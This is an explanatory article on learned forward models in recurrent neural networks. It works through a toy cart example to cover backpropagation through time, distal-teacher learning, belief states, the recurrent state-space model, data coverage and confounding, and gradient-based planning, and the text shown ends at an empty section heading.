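# Forward models and goal-directed planning in recurrent neural networks

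## Forward models, recurrent networks and what planning with them means

A forward model is a learned function that takes the current state of a system and an action and predicts the next state. A controller can use it to compare several actions before taking any of them, and pick the one whose predicted result is closest to a goal. Many forward models are recurrent neural networks, which keep a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and update it with the new input at each time step. This lets their predictions draw on earlier inputs as well as the current one.

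Fei-Fei Li's *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (World Labs, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. Neural network researchers took it up in the late 1980s, and many of the basic methods date from around 1990.

### A cart whose velocity is out of view

The state of a system is a complete description of it at one moment, including every position and velocity. An observation is the part of the state that reaches the agent (the person, robot or program that acts), such as a camera image. An action is what the agent does in response. When observations leave out part of the state, researchers call the problem a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

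A cart on a straight line is enough to show most of what follows. It has a position x and a velocity v, and at each time step the agent gives it a push a, which may be negative. The push changes the velocity, and the new velocity moves the cart:

v' = v + a
x' = x + v'

A perfect forward model of the cart would compute exactly these two lines, but the camera records only x. Suppose a picture shows the cart at position 5 and the agent does not push. If the cart was rolling right at speed 1, the next picture will show it at 6. If it was rolling left at speed 1, the next picture will show it at 4. A network that receives only the current picture, and learns by minimising squared error on data where both cases are equally common, will predict 5, which is wrong in both cases. A bigger network would do no better, because the input doesn't show which way the cart is rolling.

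The past can supply it. At each step a recurrent network computes

h' = f(h, o, a)

where h is the hidden state from the previous step, o the new observation, a the action, and f a function whose weights training adjusts. A further function reads the prediction of the next observation off h'. For the cart one can write a good enough f by hand. Let h hold the previous position p. When the new picture shows x, the velocity must be x − p, the push turns it into x − p + a, and the next position is x + (x − p) + a. The network then stores x and the new velocity for the next step. If the cart was at 4 and is now at 5, the prediction without a push is 6; if it was at 6 and is now at 5, the prediction is 4. Only the first picture of a run remains ambiguous.

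If the camera fails briefly, the network can use its own predicted position instead of the missing picture and continue, as long as it still receives the pushes. Feeding its predictions back in this way for many steps, with pushes that have not been carried out, produces an imagined trajectory, or rollout.

In *Backpropagation Through Time*, Werbos (1990) described the prediction problem as training a network to predict the next observation from an observation and an action. To show why the network needs memory, he gave the example of a ball that rolls under the near side of a table. Once the ball is out of sight, nothing in the current picture indicates that it is there, so a network that uses only that picture cannot predict that the ball may come out on the far side.

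A cruder form of memory is also possible, in which a non-recurrent network sees several recent pictures at once. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, compared the two approaches on Atari games. They replaced one layer of a standard game-playing network, which normally reads the last four frames, with a recurrent layer and gave the new network a single frame per step. One frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is going. The researchers made the task harder by blanking each frame with probability one half, and the recurrent network still played well. Some units in its recurrent layer responded to events that no single frame reveals, such as the ball bouncing off a paddle.

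A non-recurrent network with ten stacked frames had the same history to work from as the recurrent one. Across nine ordinary games, the recurrent network did about as well as the standard one on average, though it scored much higher on Frostbite and less than half as much on Beam Rider. When the researchers trained both networks on intact games and blanked frames only at test time, the recurrent network lost less of its performance. Both networks were model-free, so they estimated how much reward each action would bring but did not predict frames. The experiment is therefore evidence that a hidden state can hold a missing velocity, but it does not show how well a recurrent network predicts.

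"World model" here means a forward model of an agent's environment, usually one with this kind of memory. A video generator that accepts no actions, however realistic, is therefore not a world model. Others use the term differently. World Labs sorts the systems now called world models into renderers, which output pixels for people to look at, simulators, which output states, and planners, which output actions. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its frames look, while a reinforcement learning researcher judges it by whether an agent performs better, so progress in one sense need not be progress in the other. In November 2026, *WorldFoundry* (2026) still described the lack of a precise shared definition as an obstacle to research.

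### Sending an error back through time

Training f poses a problem that ordinary networks do not have, because a bad prediction at step 20 may come from something the hidden state should have kept at step 3. Backpropagation through time is the standard way to trace the error to its source. It unfolds the recurrent network into a chain with one copy per time step, all sharing the same weights, and runs the chain forward while recording every intermediate value. It then works backwards from the last step, computing how much the error would change if each earlier quantity changed slightly. Each weight appears in every copy, so its derivative is the sum of the contributions from all the steps, as IEEE's *Backpropagation through time* explains.

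The backward pass computes the total effect of an early quantity, including its indirect effects through later ones. Werbos illustrates this with two equations, z₂ = 4z₁ and z₃ = 3z₁ + 5z₂. The direct effect of z₁ on z₃ is 3. But z₁ also changes z₂, which adds 5 × 4 = 20, so the total effect is 23.

The cart works the same way. After three pushes its position is

x₃ = x₀ + 3v₀ + 3a₁ + 2a₂ + a₃

The first push counts three times because the speed it adds moves the cart on all three steps. If the cart ends up one unit short of where it should be, a single backward sweep assigns the three pushes sensitivities of 3, 2 and 1. These are derivatives with respect to actions, which can be used to improve a plan. The same sweep also gives derivatives with respect to weights, which can be used to train a network. The method has to store the intermediate values of the entire run and can start the sweep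 only once the run has ended, which in Werbos's view ruled out learning in real time.

### Why running the model backwards is harder

An inverse model takes the current state and a desired outcome and returns the action that leads from one to the other, which is what a controller needs. For a single step of the cart, the inverse is easy to write down, since the push needed to reach a target x* is x* − x − v.

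The obvious way to learn an inverse model is direct inverse modelling, which means trying random actions, recording what each leads to, and training a network to map the outcome back to the action. *Feed-forward networks as internal models* (Hoffmann, 2005) explains that this can fail when several actions lead to the same outcome, because the network averages those actions and the average may not produce that outcome. The same averaging put the cart at 5, but here it happens because more than one action is correct, not because the input lacks information.

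The average of two correct actions is sometimes also correct. From rest, two pushes move the cart by 2a₁ + a₂. The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 2) both move it by 2, and so does their average, (0.5, 1). Vijayakumar's lecture notes, *Learning with Distal Teachers*, state that a network can learn a non-unique inverse in this way only if the set of correct actions is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two correct actions is also correct.

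A robot arm with two links of length 1 violates the condition. Suppose the target is at distance 1 straight ahead. The hand reaches it if the shoulder turns 60 degrees to the left and the elbow bends 120 degrees back to the right, and the mirror image of this posture works too. The average of the two postures has both angles at zero, so the arm is straight and the hand is at distance 2 instead of 1.

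Forward models don't have this problem, because an action in a given state has one outcome, or at worst one distribution of outcomes. Averaging over noise in the data is then more or less the right thing to do.

### Learning from a distant teacher

Jordan and Rumelhart (1991), in *Internal World Models and Supervised Learning*, proposed using the easier mapping, from actions to outcomes, to learn the harder one, from outcomes to actions. They described the method at length in a 1992 paper. They called the situation "learning with a distal teacher" because the teacher can specify the outcome, such as where the hand should end up, but not the joint angles or motor commands needed to get it there.

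In the first stage of training, a forward model learns from observed actions and their effects. In the second, the experimenter freezes the model's weights and connects a controller in front of it. The controller receives a target and outputs an action, the model predicts the action's outcome, and training adjusts the controller until the predicted outcome matches the target.

For a cart with target x*, actual outcome x' and squared error J = ½(x* − x')², the derivative with respect to a controller weight w is

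∂J/∂w = −(x* − x') · (∂x'/∂a) · (∂a/∂w)

The agent can measure the first factor and calculate the last from the controller's own equations. The middle factor, how the outcome changes with the action, depends on the outside world and nobody has a formula for it, so the agent gets it from the forward model.

This removes the averaging because the error now depends on outcomes. In the arm example, the straight posture misses by one unit, while either bent posture has zero error, so the controller can settle on one of them. Vijayakumar adds an optional penalty on large actions for cases where the choice of solution matters.

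How accurate the forward model has to be depends on whether training uses the real error or the predicted one. Suppose a cart model has learned that pushes are half as strong as they really are, so it predicts x + v + 0.5a. The cart is at 0 with velocity 1, and the target is 3, so the right push is 2. If training uses the real error, x* − x', and takes only the derivative from the model, each correction is half the proper size but in the right direction, and the corrections stop only when the cart really lands on 3. If training uses the predicted error instead, it stops at a push of 4, where the model predicts 3 but the real cart lands on 5. A crude model is therefore tolerable as long as the error is measured on the real system. A controller that learns only from predictions inherits the model's mistakes, and so does a planner that relies only on them.

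### Goals, rewards and a pole to balance

So far the goal has been a desired state, and the score of an action is the distance between that state and the predicted one. Many tasks instead use reward, a number the agent receives at each step and whose total it tries to maximise. A desired state can be expressed as reward, for instance as +1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, but reward also covers tasks with no final state to aim at, such as saving energy. Werbos described training an action network through a model to maximise a sum of this kind, and listed applications from moving robot arms to the profits of the gas industry. The model then has to predict reward as well as the next state, and Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *World Models* that the usual definition of a model in model-based reinforcement learning includes both predictors.

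In *Learning to Control an Unstable System with Forward Modeling*, from around 1990, Jordan and Jacobs ran an early test of learning with almost no feedback. They simulated a cart with a pole hinged on top, and the only signal was that the pole had fallen too far or the cart had run out of track. They trained a network to predict the inverse of the time left until failure from the state and the push, then adjusted the controller to lower that prediction. The controller learned to balance the pole in 18 of 20 runs. The task was not trivial, since only 15 of 10,000 controller settings on a grid in the region of their solutions could do it. They called the predictor a forward model, but today it would be considered closer to a value function, which estimates the total future reward from a state.

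Jordan and Jacobs also identify a weakness in their method. The controller computed the push from the state, so the predictor could in principle give the push arbitrary weights, forecast failure accurately from the state alone, and still give the controller meaningless derivatives. They reduced this risk by tripling the learning rate on the connections from the push. Brody (1991), in *Fast Learning with Predictive Forward Models*, changed the architecture to cancel the redundancy between state and push, and cut the learning time on the same kind of task by a factor of about 50 to 100.

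### Planning and trained reflexes

Planning here means choosing actions by comparing their predicted consequences. For example, the original cart starts at rest at position 0, each push can be −1, 0 or 1, and the goal is to be at rest at position 1 after two steps. When the model is run on all nine possible sequences, only pushing right and then left to brake reaches the goal. If the goal changes to position −1, comparing the sequences again with the same model gives the mirror-image plan.

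A policy maps the current state directly to an action, without a search. A policy trained on the first task could push and brake just as well as the planner, with far less computation. It would have no basis for performing the second task, however, unless the goal was among its inputs during training. Good performance on one familiar task therefore does not show whether a system is using a policy or planning.

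By this standard Jordan and Rumelhart's controller is a reflex. It was trained using a forward model, but after training it acts without making predictions. Some authors would still call this planning. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a draft chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, uses the word for any process that "takes a model as input and produces or improves a policy". In its main example an agent learns a maze of 47 positions and, after every real step, also practises on transitions recalled from its model. The agent needed about 25 trips to find a near-optimal route without practice, about five trips with five practice updates per step, and three with fifty. The model made learning faster, but the agent chose each move only by looking up stored values.

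Planning and controller training can both use a forward model's derivative of the outcome with respect to the action. A planner can use it to adjust only the action it is about to take, then repeat the calculation at the next step. A training procedure can use it to adjust the weights of a controller, which then acts without the model.

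## How a recurrent network learns to predict the consequences of actions

A forward model can learn from recordings that nobody has labelled, because each observation is the correct answer to the prediction from the step before. An agent acts for a while and stores what it saw and did as a sequence o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, o₃ and so on. The training program cuts the recordings into stretches, for instance of 50 steps, and runs the network through each of them. It gives the network o₁ and a₁, the network updates its hidden state and predicts o₂, and the program notes the error. Then it feeds in the true o₂ together with a₂, whatever the network had predicted, and goes on to the next step. After the last step, backpropagation through time traces the errors back, and every weight changes slightly in the direction that would have made them smaller. Training reduces the one-step loss,

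L = Σₜ (oₜ₊₁ − ôₜ₊₁)²

where ôₜ₊₁ is the network's prediction after it has received everything up to oₜ and aₜ.

Feeding the network the true observation at every step during training is called teacher forcing. It keeps early errors out of later inputs. But it also means the network is never trained with its own predictions as input, and these replace the true observations during a rollout. Some researchers therefore train on several steps at once.

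In *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, from about 1990, Schmidhuber built a complete agent around the one-step loss, using two recurrent networks, a model and a controller. The controller has ordinary inputs and also "pain" and "pleasure" units that report reward. The model learns to predict all of these inputs, not just pain, because an action may lead to pain only by affecting the other inputs, in which case the derivative of pain with respect to the action has to be computed through those inputs. The controller then learns through the model, as in Jordan and Rumelhart's scheme, but both networks have memory, so the agent can handle consequences that arrive several steps after their cause.

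Two students tested the method on a cart and pole with the velocities hidden. Before learning, the pole fell after about 25 steps on average. Within a few hundred trials, some attempts lasted more than 1,000 steps, although the controller never learned to balance the pole indefinitely. The best results came from a variant that used the exact equations of motion instead of the learned model, so they are better evidence for the controller's learning method than for the quality of the model.

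### How the hidden state comes to hold a velocity

The cart with the hidden velocity is simple enough to follow the learning by hand. Take a small network that keeps the previous position p in its hidden state and predicts

x̂' = x + w(x − p) + ua

Both weights start at 0, so at first the network predicts that the cart will stay where it is. In the first example the cart was at 4, is now at 5 and gets no push. It rolls on to 6, so the prediction is 1 too low. Gradient descent on half the squared error changes w by the learning rate times the error times (x − p), and with a learning rate of 0.5 this raises w to 0.5. In the next example the cart was at 6 and is now at 5. The network predicts 4.5, but the cart goes to 4. The error (−0.5) and x − p (−1) are both negative, so w rises again, to 0.75. It continues towards 1, where w(x − p) equals the velocity. Examples with pushes bring u to 1 in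 the same way. A network without p would have received opposite corrections from the two examples and kept predicting 5.

The loss doesn't include velocity, but the network learns to compute it because the next position depends on it. In this example the experimenter chose to have the network store p, but a full recurrent network also learns what to store, through backpropagation through time.

The same thing happens with camera images. In *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) trained PlaNet, an agent that plans with a learned recurrent model, on images of simulated bodies such as a running cheetah. They then froze the model and trained small networks to read the simulator's true positions and velocities from the model's internal state. These networks could recover most of this information, and it remained accurate when the model kept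 running without new images for longer than the agent's planning horizon.

### Belief states

Two sharp pictures settle the cart's velocity. With blurred pictures some doubt would remain, and the best summary of the past would be a probability for each possible velocity. A belief state is a summary of this kind, a probability distribution over the states of the world given everything observed and done so far. In the notation of Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Bayes' rule updates it after each action a and observation o:

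b'(s') = η · O(o | s', a) · Σₛ T(s' | s, a) · b(s)

Here T is the probability of moving from state s to state s', O is the probability of the observation in the new state, and η rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the cart is equally likely to roll left or right, and a blurred picture indicates the correct direction 80% of the time. After one picture that indicates "right", the belief in "right" is 0.8. After a second, it is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94.

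Once a belief state is known, the rest of the history doesn't help predict the future. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) uses this property to define belief states in general. A summary of the history is a belief state if the expected value of any function of the future is the same given the summary as given the whole history. A network's hidden state can meet this definition without being a list of probabilities.

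Ordinary prediction training seems to produce such summaries. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained recurrent networks and transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences that contained no actions. The sequences came from generators whose exact belief states they could calculate. A fixed linear map plus a constant could recover those belief states from the networks' internal activity. The same procedure gave large errors on randomly initialised networks, so the representation of belief states came from training.

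Kuo and colleagues compared two kinds of agent. One had a recurrent network that learned to predict observations and rewards, and the other had a recurrent network that learned from reward alone. The tasks included choosing between slot machines with unknown odds, and choosing between two doors, one of which hides a tiger. To measure how closely the hidden states matched the exact beliefs, the researchers trained networks to translate each into the other. The predictive agents came closer to the exact beliefs, even in tasks where both kinds of agent acted optimally. Only the predictive agents learned the best policy in a task where one arm of a slot machine pays little but reveals which of ten others pays best.

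A recurrent network trained only on reward still learns to store part of a belief about the environment's state in its memory. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts (2022) followed recurrent networks as they learned to estimate future reward. During training, the networks' hidden states came to carry more information about the variables that mattered for control and less about the others.

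### When several futures are possible

Even a network with perfect memory cannot predict every outcome. Suppose the cart stands at 5, there are holes at 4 and 6, and a gust will move it one unit left or right with equal probability. Predicting the average, 5, again minimizes the expected squared error, but the cart cannot end up there. A planner using this model would rate position 5 as safe, even though the cart is certain to land in a hole. In a 2015 report, *On Learning to Think*, Schmidhuber identified this as a fundamental problem of the early recurrent models, including his own. In a noisy environment, they usually learn only the expected value of what comes next.

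One remedy is to let the network output several candidate outcomes, each with a probability πₖ, a mean μₖ and a spread σₖ. The loss for one step becomes

−ln Σₖ πₖ N(o'; μₖ, σₖ²)

where N is the bell curve of a normal distribution. The loss is low when the mixture gave a high probability to what actually happened. For the gust, the best mixture has one narrow peak at 4 and another at 6. An influential world model of 2018 worked this way, as Zidan and colleagues recount. A separate network compressed each image into a short code, and a recurrent network predicted a mixture of possible next codes.

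Another remedy is to draw a random latent state first and calculate the observation from it. Each draw then represents one complete future, and if the hidden state is updated with it, all later predictions can be consistent with it. In a rollout where the gust blew the cart left, for example, the cart stays in the left hole. Training is difficult because the recordings don't include the latent state for each observation, so a second network, the encoder, has to infer it from the observation.

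### The recurrent state-space model

Hafner and colleagues' recurrent state-space model, or RSSM, combines an ordinary hidden state with a random latent state. It has five parts:

- Deterministic path: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- Prior: sₜ ~ p(sₜ | hₜ)
- Posterior: sₜ ~ q(sₜ | hₜ, oₜ)
- Observation model: oₜ ~ p(oₜ | hₜ, sₜ)
- Reward model: rₜ ~ p(rₜ | hₜ, sₜ)

The sign ~ means that the model draws a value from the distribution on the right. The deterministic path f is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much of the old hidden state it keeps. In PlaNet, the GRU had 200 units and the stochastic state s had 30 numbers. The prior predicts s before the new image arrives, and the posterior infers s using the image.

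During training, and whenever the agent has just received an image, the model draws s from the posterior. In a rollout there is no image, so it draws s from the prior instead, and everything else stays the same. The model can therefore predict future states without generating images, which lets the planner score thousands of action sequences at each step. Replacing the posterior with the prior works only because the image reaches the rest of the model solely through s. If h received the image directly, the network could reconstruct the image without learning to predict s.

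With s drawn from the posterior, the loss for a sequence is

L = Σₜ { −ln p(oₜ | hₜ, sₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, sₜ) + KL[q(sₜ | hₜ, oₜ) ‖ p(sₜ | hₜ)] }

The first two terms amount to squared errors in reconstructing the image and the reward. The third is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly the prior predicts the posterior and is zero when the two distributions are the same. Averaged over the draws, L is at least the negative log-probability that the model assigns to the recorded observations and rewards, so lowering L raises a lower bound on that probability.

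Suppose s encodes the cart's displacement, the gust has moved the cart one unit right, and the posterior is a normal distribution centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the prior is equally narrow but centred on 0, the divergence is 50. If the prior is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the divergence is about 2.3. Training therefore widens the prior where the future is uncertain and narrows it where the hidden state makes the outcome predictable. The divergence term also pulls the posterior towards the prior, which tends to keep the encoder from recording unpredictable details.

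Too much of that pull would remove information from s, so PlaNet ignored divergences below a threshold. DreamerV3, a successor of PlaNet, uses two copies of the divergence with separate weights (Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte, 2026, *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*). One copy changes only the prior and the other only the posterior, so the designer can make the predictions adapt to the encoder more strongly than the encoder adapts to them.

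Hafner and colleagues tested whether both paths matter by running the agent on six control tasks with the full RSSM, a purely deterministic GRU and a purely stochastic model. The full model did best on all six. Without the deterministic path, the agent remembered less over many steps, perhaps because noise accumulates. If each of 50 steps adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a stored number, the final error has a standard deviation of about 0.7. A stochastic model could learn to set the noise to zero for whatever it has to remember, but training may not find that solution.

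Removing the stochastic path did even more harm, and the agent failed to learn even though the simulated bodies obey deterministic physics. Hafner and colleagues suggest that the stochastic path may help because the starting state is partly hidden, which makes the future uncertain to the agent, and that the noise may also favour plans with some margin for error. The experiment measured how well the agents controlled the bodies, so we can't tell from it whether the stochastic path improved prediction or made planning safer.

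### What the data must contain

PlaNet began with five episodes of random actions. It then alternated between 100 training updates and one new episode, in which it followed its own plans with a little noise added. A version that collected all its data with random actions did worse on every task and failed on three. In one of these three tasks, a walker has to stand up before it can walk, and random movements probably produce few examples of walking.

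Collecting data with the agent's own plans carries a different risk, which Schmidhuber had called "deadlock". If a flawed model makes one action look best, the controller repeats it, and the model never receives the examples that would correct its predictions for the alternatives. To prevent this, he proposed making the controller's actions partly random, with an adjustable amount of randomness, and giving it extra reward wherever the model's predictions were wrong.

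Recordings of a skilled driver can be worse training data than recordings of random actions. Suppose every recorded run starts with the cart rolling, and the driver immediately cancels the motion with a push of a = −v, so the cart always stays where it is. The small network from the earlier example, with both weights at 0, predicts this with zero error and therefore learns nothing. It would also predict no movement for a push in the other direction. More recordings of this driver would not help, because every model with w = u fits them perfectly.

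Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, state the general case. If a policy π chose the recorded actions, the recordings follow

T^π(s' | s) = ∫ T(s' | s, a) π(a | s) da

which is the true dynamics T averaged over what the policy usually does. Where the policy nearly always takes the same action, a model can fit the data by learning this average and ignoring the action it receives. The researchers tested models that had learned from Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a block into place. In those recordings an agent far from the block is nearly always moving towards it. When the new task was to avoid the block, the models failed, although every position and every movement had occurred in training and only the combinations were new. Predictors that received the true state instead of images also got worse, so poor vision was not the whole explanation.

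These were transformers and generative image models. But the equation does not depend on the architecture, so a recurrent network trained on the same recordings with the same loss faces the same ambiguity.

Training on a wider range of actions helps a model predict their consequences. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) tested six robot models that had learned from expert demonstrations, and their error rose by 2.2 to 4.8 centimetres when the requested actions departed from the expert's. Training on more varied actions improved all six. Failures are useful too. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) trained two copies of a latent dynamics model on the same 200 demonstrations plus 1,000 further episodes each. One copy's extra episodes came from an early version of a robot policy with more varied behaviour, and the other's came from the final, more uniform version. The early policy's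 data, which included failures, gave lower prediction error at every horizon on both tasks. A planner especially needs this variety because it must score actions that the expert did not choose. *pico-WAM* (2026) generated such actions by branching a simulator into alternatives, which made the model better at ranking plans by cost.

### When an action is a symptom of its cause

Even with varied actions in the data, a model can learn the wrong effect if something hidden influences both the action and the outcome. Suppose the cart is at rest, and on half of all days a wind moves it one unit left. The driver feels the wind and pushes right by one unit on exactly those days. The camera does not show the wind, and the cart never moves in the recordings, so a model trained on them predicts that pushing has no effect. If an agent always pushed, the cart would actually move right by 0.5 units on average,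 and if it never pushed, the cart would move left by 0.5 units on average. Poor coverage does not cause this error, because both actions are common in the data.

In statistical notation, P(Y | H, A) is the probability of outcome Y among cases with history H where action A happened to occur, and P(Y | H, do(A)) is the probability of Y when someone sets the action from outside. A planner needs the second. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, explains that the two agree when nothing outside the history influences both the action and the outcome, and every action of interest occurs in every relevant situation. Yu also constructs a family of two-action environments in which any method that only observes will choose wrongly in at least one of them, even with unlimited data, but a single informative experiment with an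 action removes the problem.

An agent that gathers its own data can meet the first condition, since its actions depend only on its observations and on deliberately added noise. Its model must then receive the same observations. The 2020 paper *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* shows that the problem returns if the model receives only the starting state and the later actions. Suppose the agent brakes whenever it sees an obstacle. A model that never receives the intermediate images learns that braking predicts a nearby obstacle, so a planner using that model could try to keep the road clear by not braking.

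### Recurrent networks and their rivals

A GRU squeezes the whole past into a hidden state of fixed size. A transformer keeps the past inputs themselves, or a window of recent ones, and at each step computes which of them bear on the prediction. A state-space model, such as S4 or Mamba, has a hidden state of fixed size but updates it linearly, in the simplest case by hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Buₜ for input uₜ. After three steps from zero this gives h₃ = A²Bu₁ + ABu₂ + Bu₃. No term has to wait for another, so a computer can process a long recording in parallel. (The RSSM described above is a separate design despite the similar name, and its GRU has to go through a recording one step at a time.)

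Architectures rank differently on speed in training than in imagination. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) replaces the RSSM's recurrent core with a transformer, which allows parallel training and direct access to past states. It still has to generate imagined steps one at a time, and each step takes more computation the longer the history it keeps. In recurrent networks and state-space models, the computation per imagined step does not depend on the length of the past.

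Burchi and colleagues provide a recent comparison of memory. In their test, Memory Maze, an agent sees a maze from the inside and must repeatedly find objects of a given colour, so it pays to remember where they are. The layout changes with every episode. The agents had similar designs but different memories, and each trained for 100 million steps. The scores count the objects they reached:

| World model | Memory | 9×9 maze | 11×11 | 13×13 | 15×15 |
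|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | recurrent (GRU) | 32.7 | 33.0 | 22.1 | 6.0 |
| TWISTER | transformer | 28.2 | 33.5 | 29.7 | 23.1 |
| R2I | state-space | 32.5 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 20.3 |
| Human player | | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |

The recurrent model matches the top score in the smallest maze, but its performance drops sharply in the largest. The state-space model scores highest in the mid-sized mazes, and with four times as much training it scored 42.0 in the largest. In a simpler version seen from above, the recurrent model beat the transformer in every maze except the largest. Burchi and colleagues suspect that the transformer has difficulty selecting the relevant past inputs at each step, while a recurrent state retains them.

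In the largest maze, DreamerV3's agent scored worst, but its images over 64 predicted frames were closer to the real ones, pixel by pixel, than those of either rival. Average image error evidently fails to measure much of what the agent needed to remember.

The researchers also let the models keep training during the test episode, so that the layout of the current maze could enter the weights as well as the hidden state. In the largest maze seen from above, this raised DreamerV3's score from 46.2 to 185.0, close to the human score of 201.0. Extra training on old data alone had almost no effect. The network could therefore represent a large maze, and the bottleneck was getting the layout into the hidden state. In the version seen from inside, the score rose only from 6.0 to 7.9, so memory cannot have been the only obstacle there.

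The linear update that makes state-space models fast also limits them. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a linear recurrence can track a belief state exactly, in logarithmic form, if the hidden state of the world changes deterministically. Each observation then multiplies the probabilities, which means adding to their logarithms, and addition is linear. When the hidden state changes at random, the update has to sum over possible previous states, which is not a linear operation on logarithms. The sum is linear in plain probabilities, but these shrink at every step unless they are rescaled, and rescaling is not linear. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) concludes that linear networks probably cannot maintain a stable belief in such worlds unless observations frequently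 reveal the full state. A GRU's nonlinear update does not have this restriction. Memory Maze hardly tests the difference, because its layout stays fixed throughout an episode.

Some designs combine the approaches. Laird and Clark (2025), in *On Memory*, gave a transformer world model with a short window several kinds of additional memory. The model received a sequence from a two-room maze and then had to regenerate it from only the first few frames. Over ten steps the best memory was an mLSTM, a recurrent network that stores associations in a matrix and gradually lets old ones fade. It reached an image similarity of 0.78, where 1 is perfect, against 0.74 for a store of uncompressed past states and 0.70 for the transformer alone. Over 50 steps, the mLSTM had the largest latent error of all the memories when the transformer received its contents as extra inputs, but it did about as well as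 a pure Mamba model when the transformer added them to its internal activity. The study used a single environment and did not test whether better recall leads to better actions.

Recurrent models are still used where tasks need only short memory or computing time is limited. *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial Observability* (October 2026) still used the RSSM as its base model. *K-PWM* (Rajkumar, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), designed for robots whose sensors report numbers instead of images, carries an explicit Gaussian belief from step to step with a simple learned transition. With little training data, its long-range predictions of partially observed simulated bodies were more accurate than those of the alternatives tested, and its speed suggests that it could be used for real-time planning. State-space models and transformers have overtaken the GRU on tasks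 that demand long memory. Transformers and generative models have also largely replaced it in planning from images towards a goal, and all five image-based world models that Nam and colleagues selected for their benchmark belong to those families.

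## Searching for a sequence of actions through the learned model

Backpropagation through time can compute the derivatives needed both to train a forward model and to search for a plan with it. During training, the recorded actions and outcomes stay fixed while the weights are adjusted until the model's predictions match the recordings. Planning instead keeps the weights fixed, replaces the recorded outcome with a goal, and adjusts the actions until the predicted end of the rollout matches that goal.

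Suppose the cart starts at rest at position 0 and should be at position 6 after three pushes. Its model predicts x = 3a₁ + 2a₂ + a₃, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(6 − x)². The search starts with all three pushes at zero, so x is 0 and the error is 6. Each update then changes every push in proportion to the error and to that push's effect on the final position:

aᵢ ← aᵢ + η · (6 − x) · ∂x/∂aᵢ

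With a step size η of 0.05, the pushes become 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The model then predicts 4.2, so the error falls to 1.8. Each further update removes 70% of the remaining error, so the next one reduces it to 0.54. In this example, the error would grow with each update if η were above 1/7.

The pushes approach 1.29, 0.86 and 0.43. The cart is still moving at a speed of about 2.6 when it reaches 6, because the loss contains no term for velocity. Adding the squared final velocity to the loss would produce a plan that brakes. Many other plans end at 6, and the search's starting point determines which one it finds.

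### An arm that heads off a rolling ball

Thrun, Möller and Linden (1990), in *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, built an early planner of this kind. They chained copies of a trained model, one for each step of the plan. Each copy predicts the next state and the reward, and passes its predicted state to the next copy, along with its hidden state if the model is recurrent. The planner compares the predicted rewards with the desired ones and sends the differences back through the chain to adjust the actions in small steps. After a set number of updates, the agent carries out only the first action, then plans again.

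The search needs an initial plan. Most of it can come from the remaining actions of the previous plan, which are still reasonable, so only the last action is missing. To fill it in, Thrun and colleagues trained an "experience network" to predict the planner's result from the current state. This network is a policy in the sense used here, but the planner improves its output, so it does less harm when it lags behind the model than it would if it chose actions alone. As the network's predictions get better, the search needs fewer updates.

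They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to approach a rolling ball. A camera recorded the positions of the hand and the ball, and the actions were changes in the joint angles. Since the camera showed only the ball's current position, the part of the model that predicted the ball was recurrent. An arm that reduces its distance to the ball at every step ends up trailing behind it. The planner looked four steps ahead, revised each plan nine times and gave each step 1.3 times the weight of the one before. With these settings, the arm took a short cut to where the ball was going. A first version on a real arm gave similar results.

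The researchers then changed the objective to require the arm to approach the ball from above. They doubled the number of updates because the experience network's first guesses no longer suited the task, but they did not retrain either network. The arm approached as required. A controller trained through the model, like Jordan and Rumelhart's, would have needed new training.

Balancing a pole caused a different problem, because the reward only recorded whether the pole was standing or had fallen. The more accurately a network models such a reward, the flatter its output is everywhere except at the moment of failure, so its derivative is close to zero and gives the search no direction. Thrun and colleagues trained a second network on the same data with a penalty on large weights, which smoothed the jump into a slope. They used the accurate network for predictions and the smooth one for derivatives.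 From most of the random starting positions, looking four steps ahead kept the pole up for more than 20,000 steps, while with random pushes it fell after about ten.

They also proposed a rule for how far to look ahead. At each step of the rollout, the planner compares the model's typical error with the effect of the first action on the prediction. If the first push changes the predicted position at step 8 by 0.1 and the model is usually wrong by 0.5, the prediction for step 8 can't help choose that push, and the plan should stop before it. They note two limits that the rule doesn't remove. Any plan has a finite length, so the search can't account for effects after the plan ends, and gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, a plan that no small change improves although a very different plan would be better.

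### Inferring the situation and the plan in one loop

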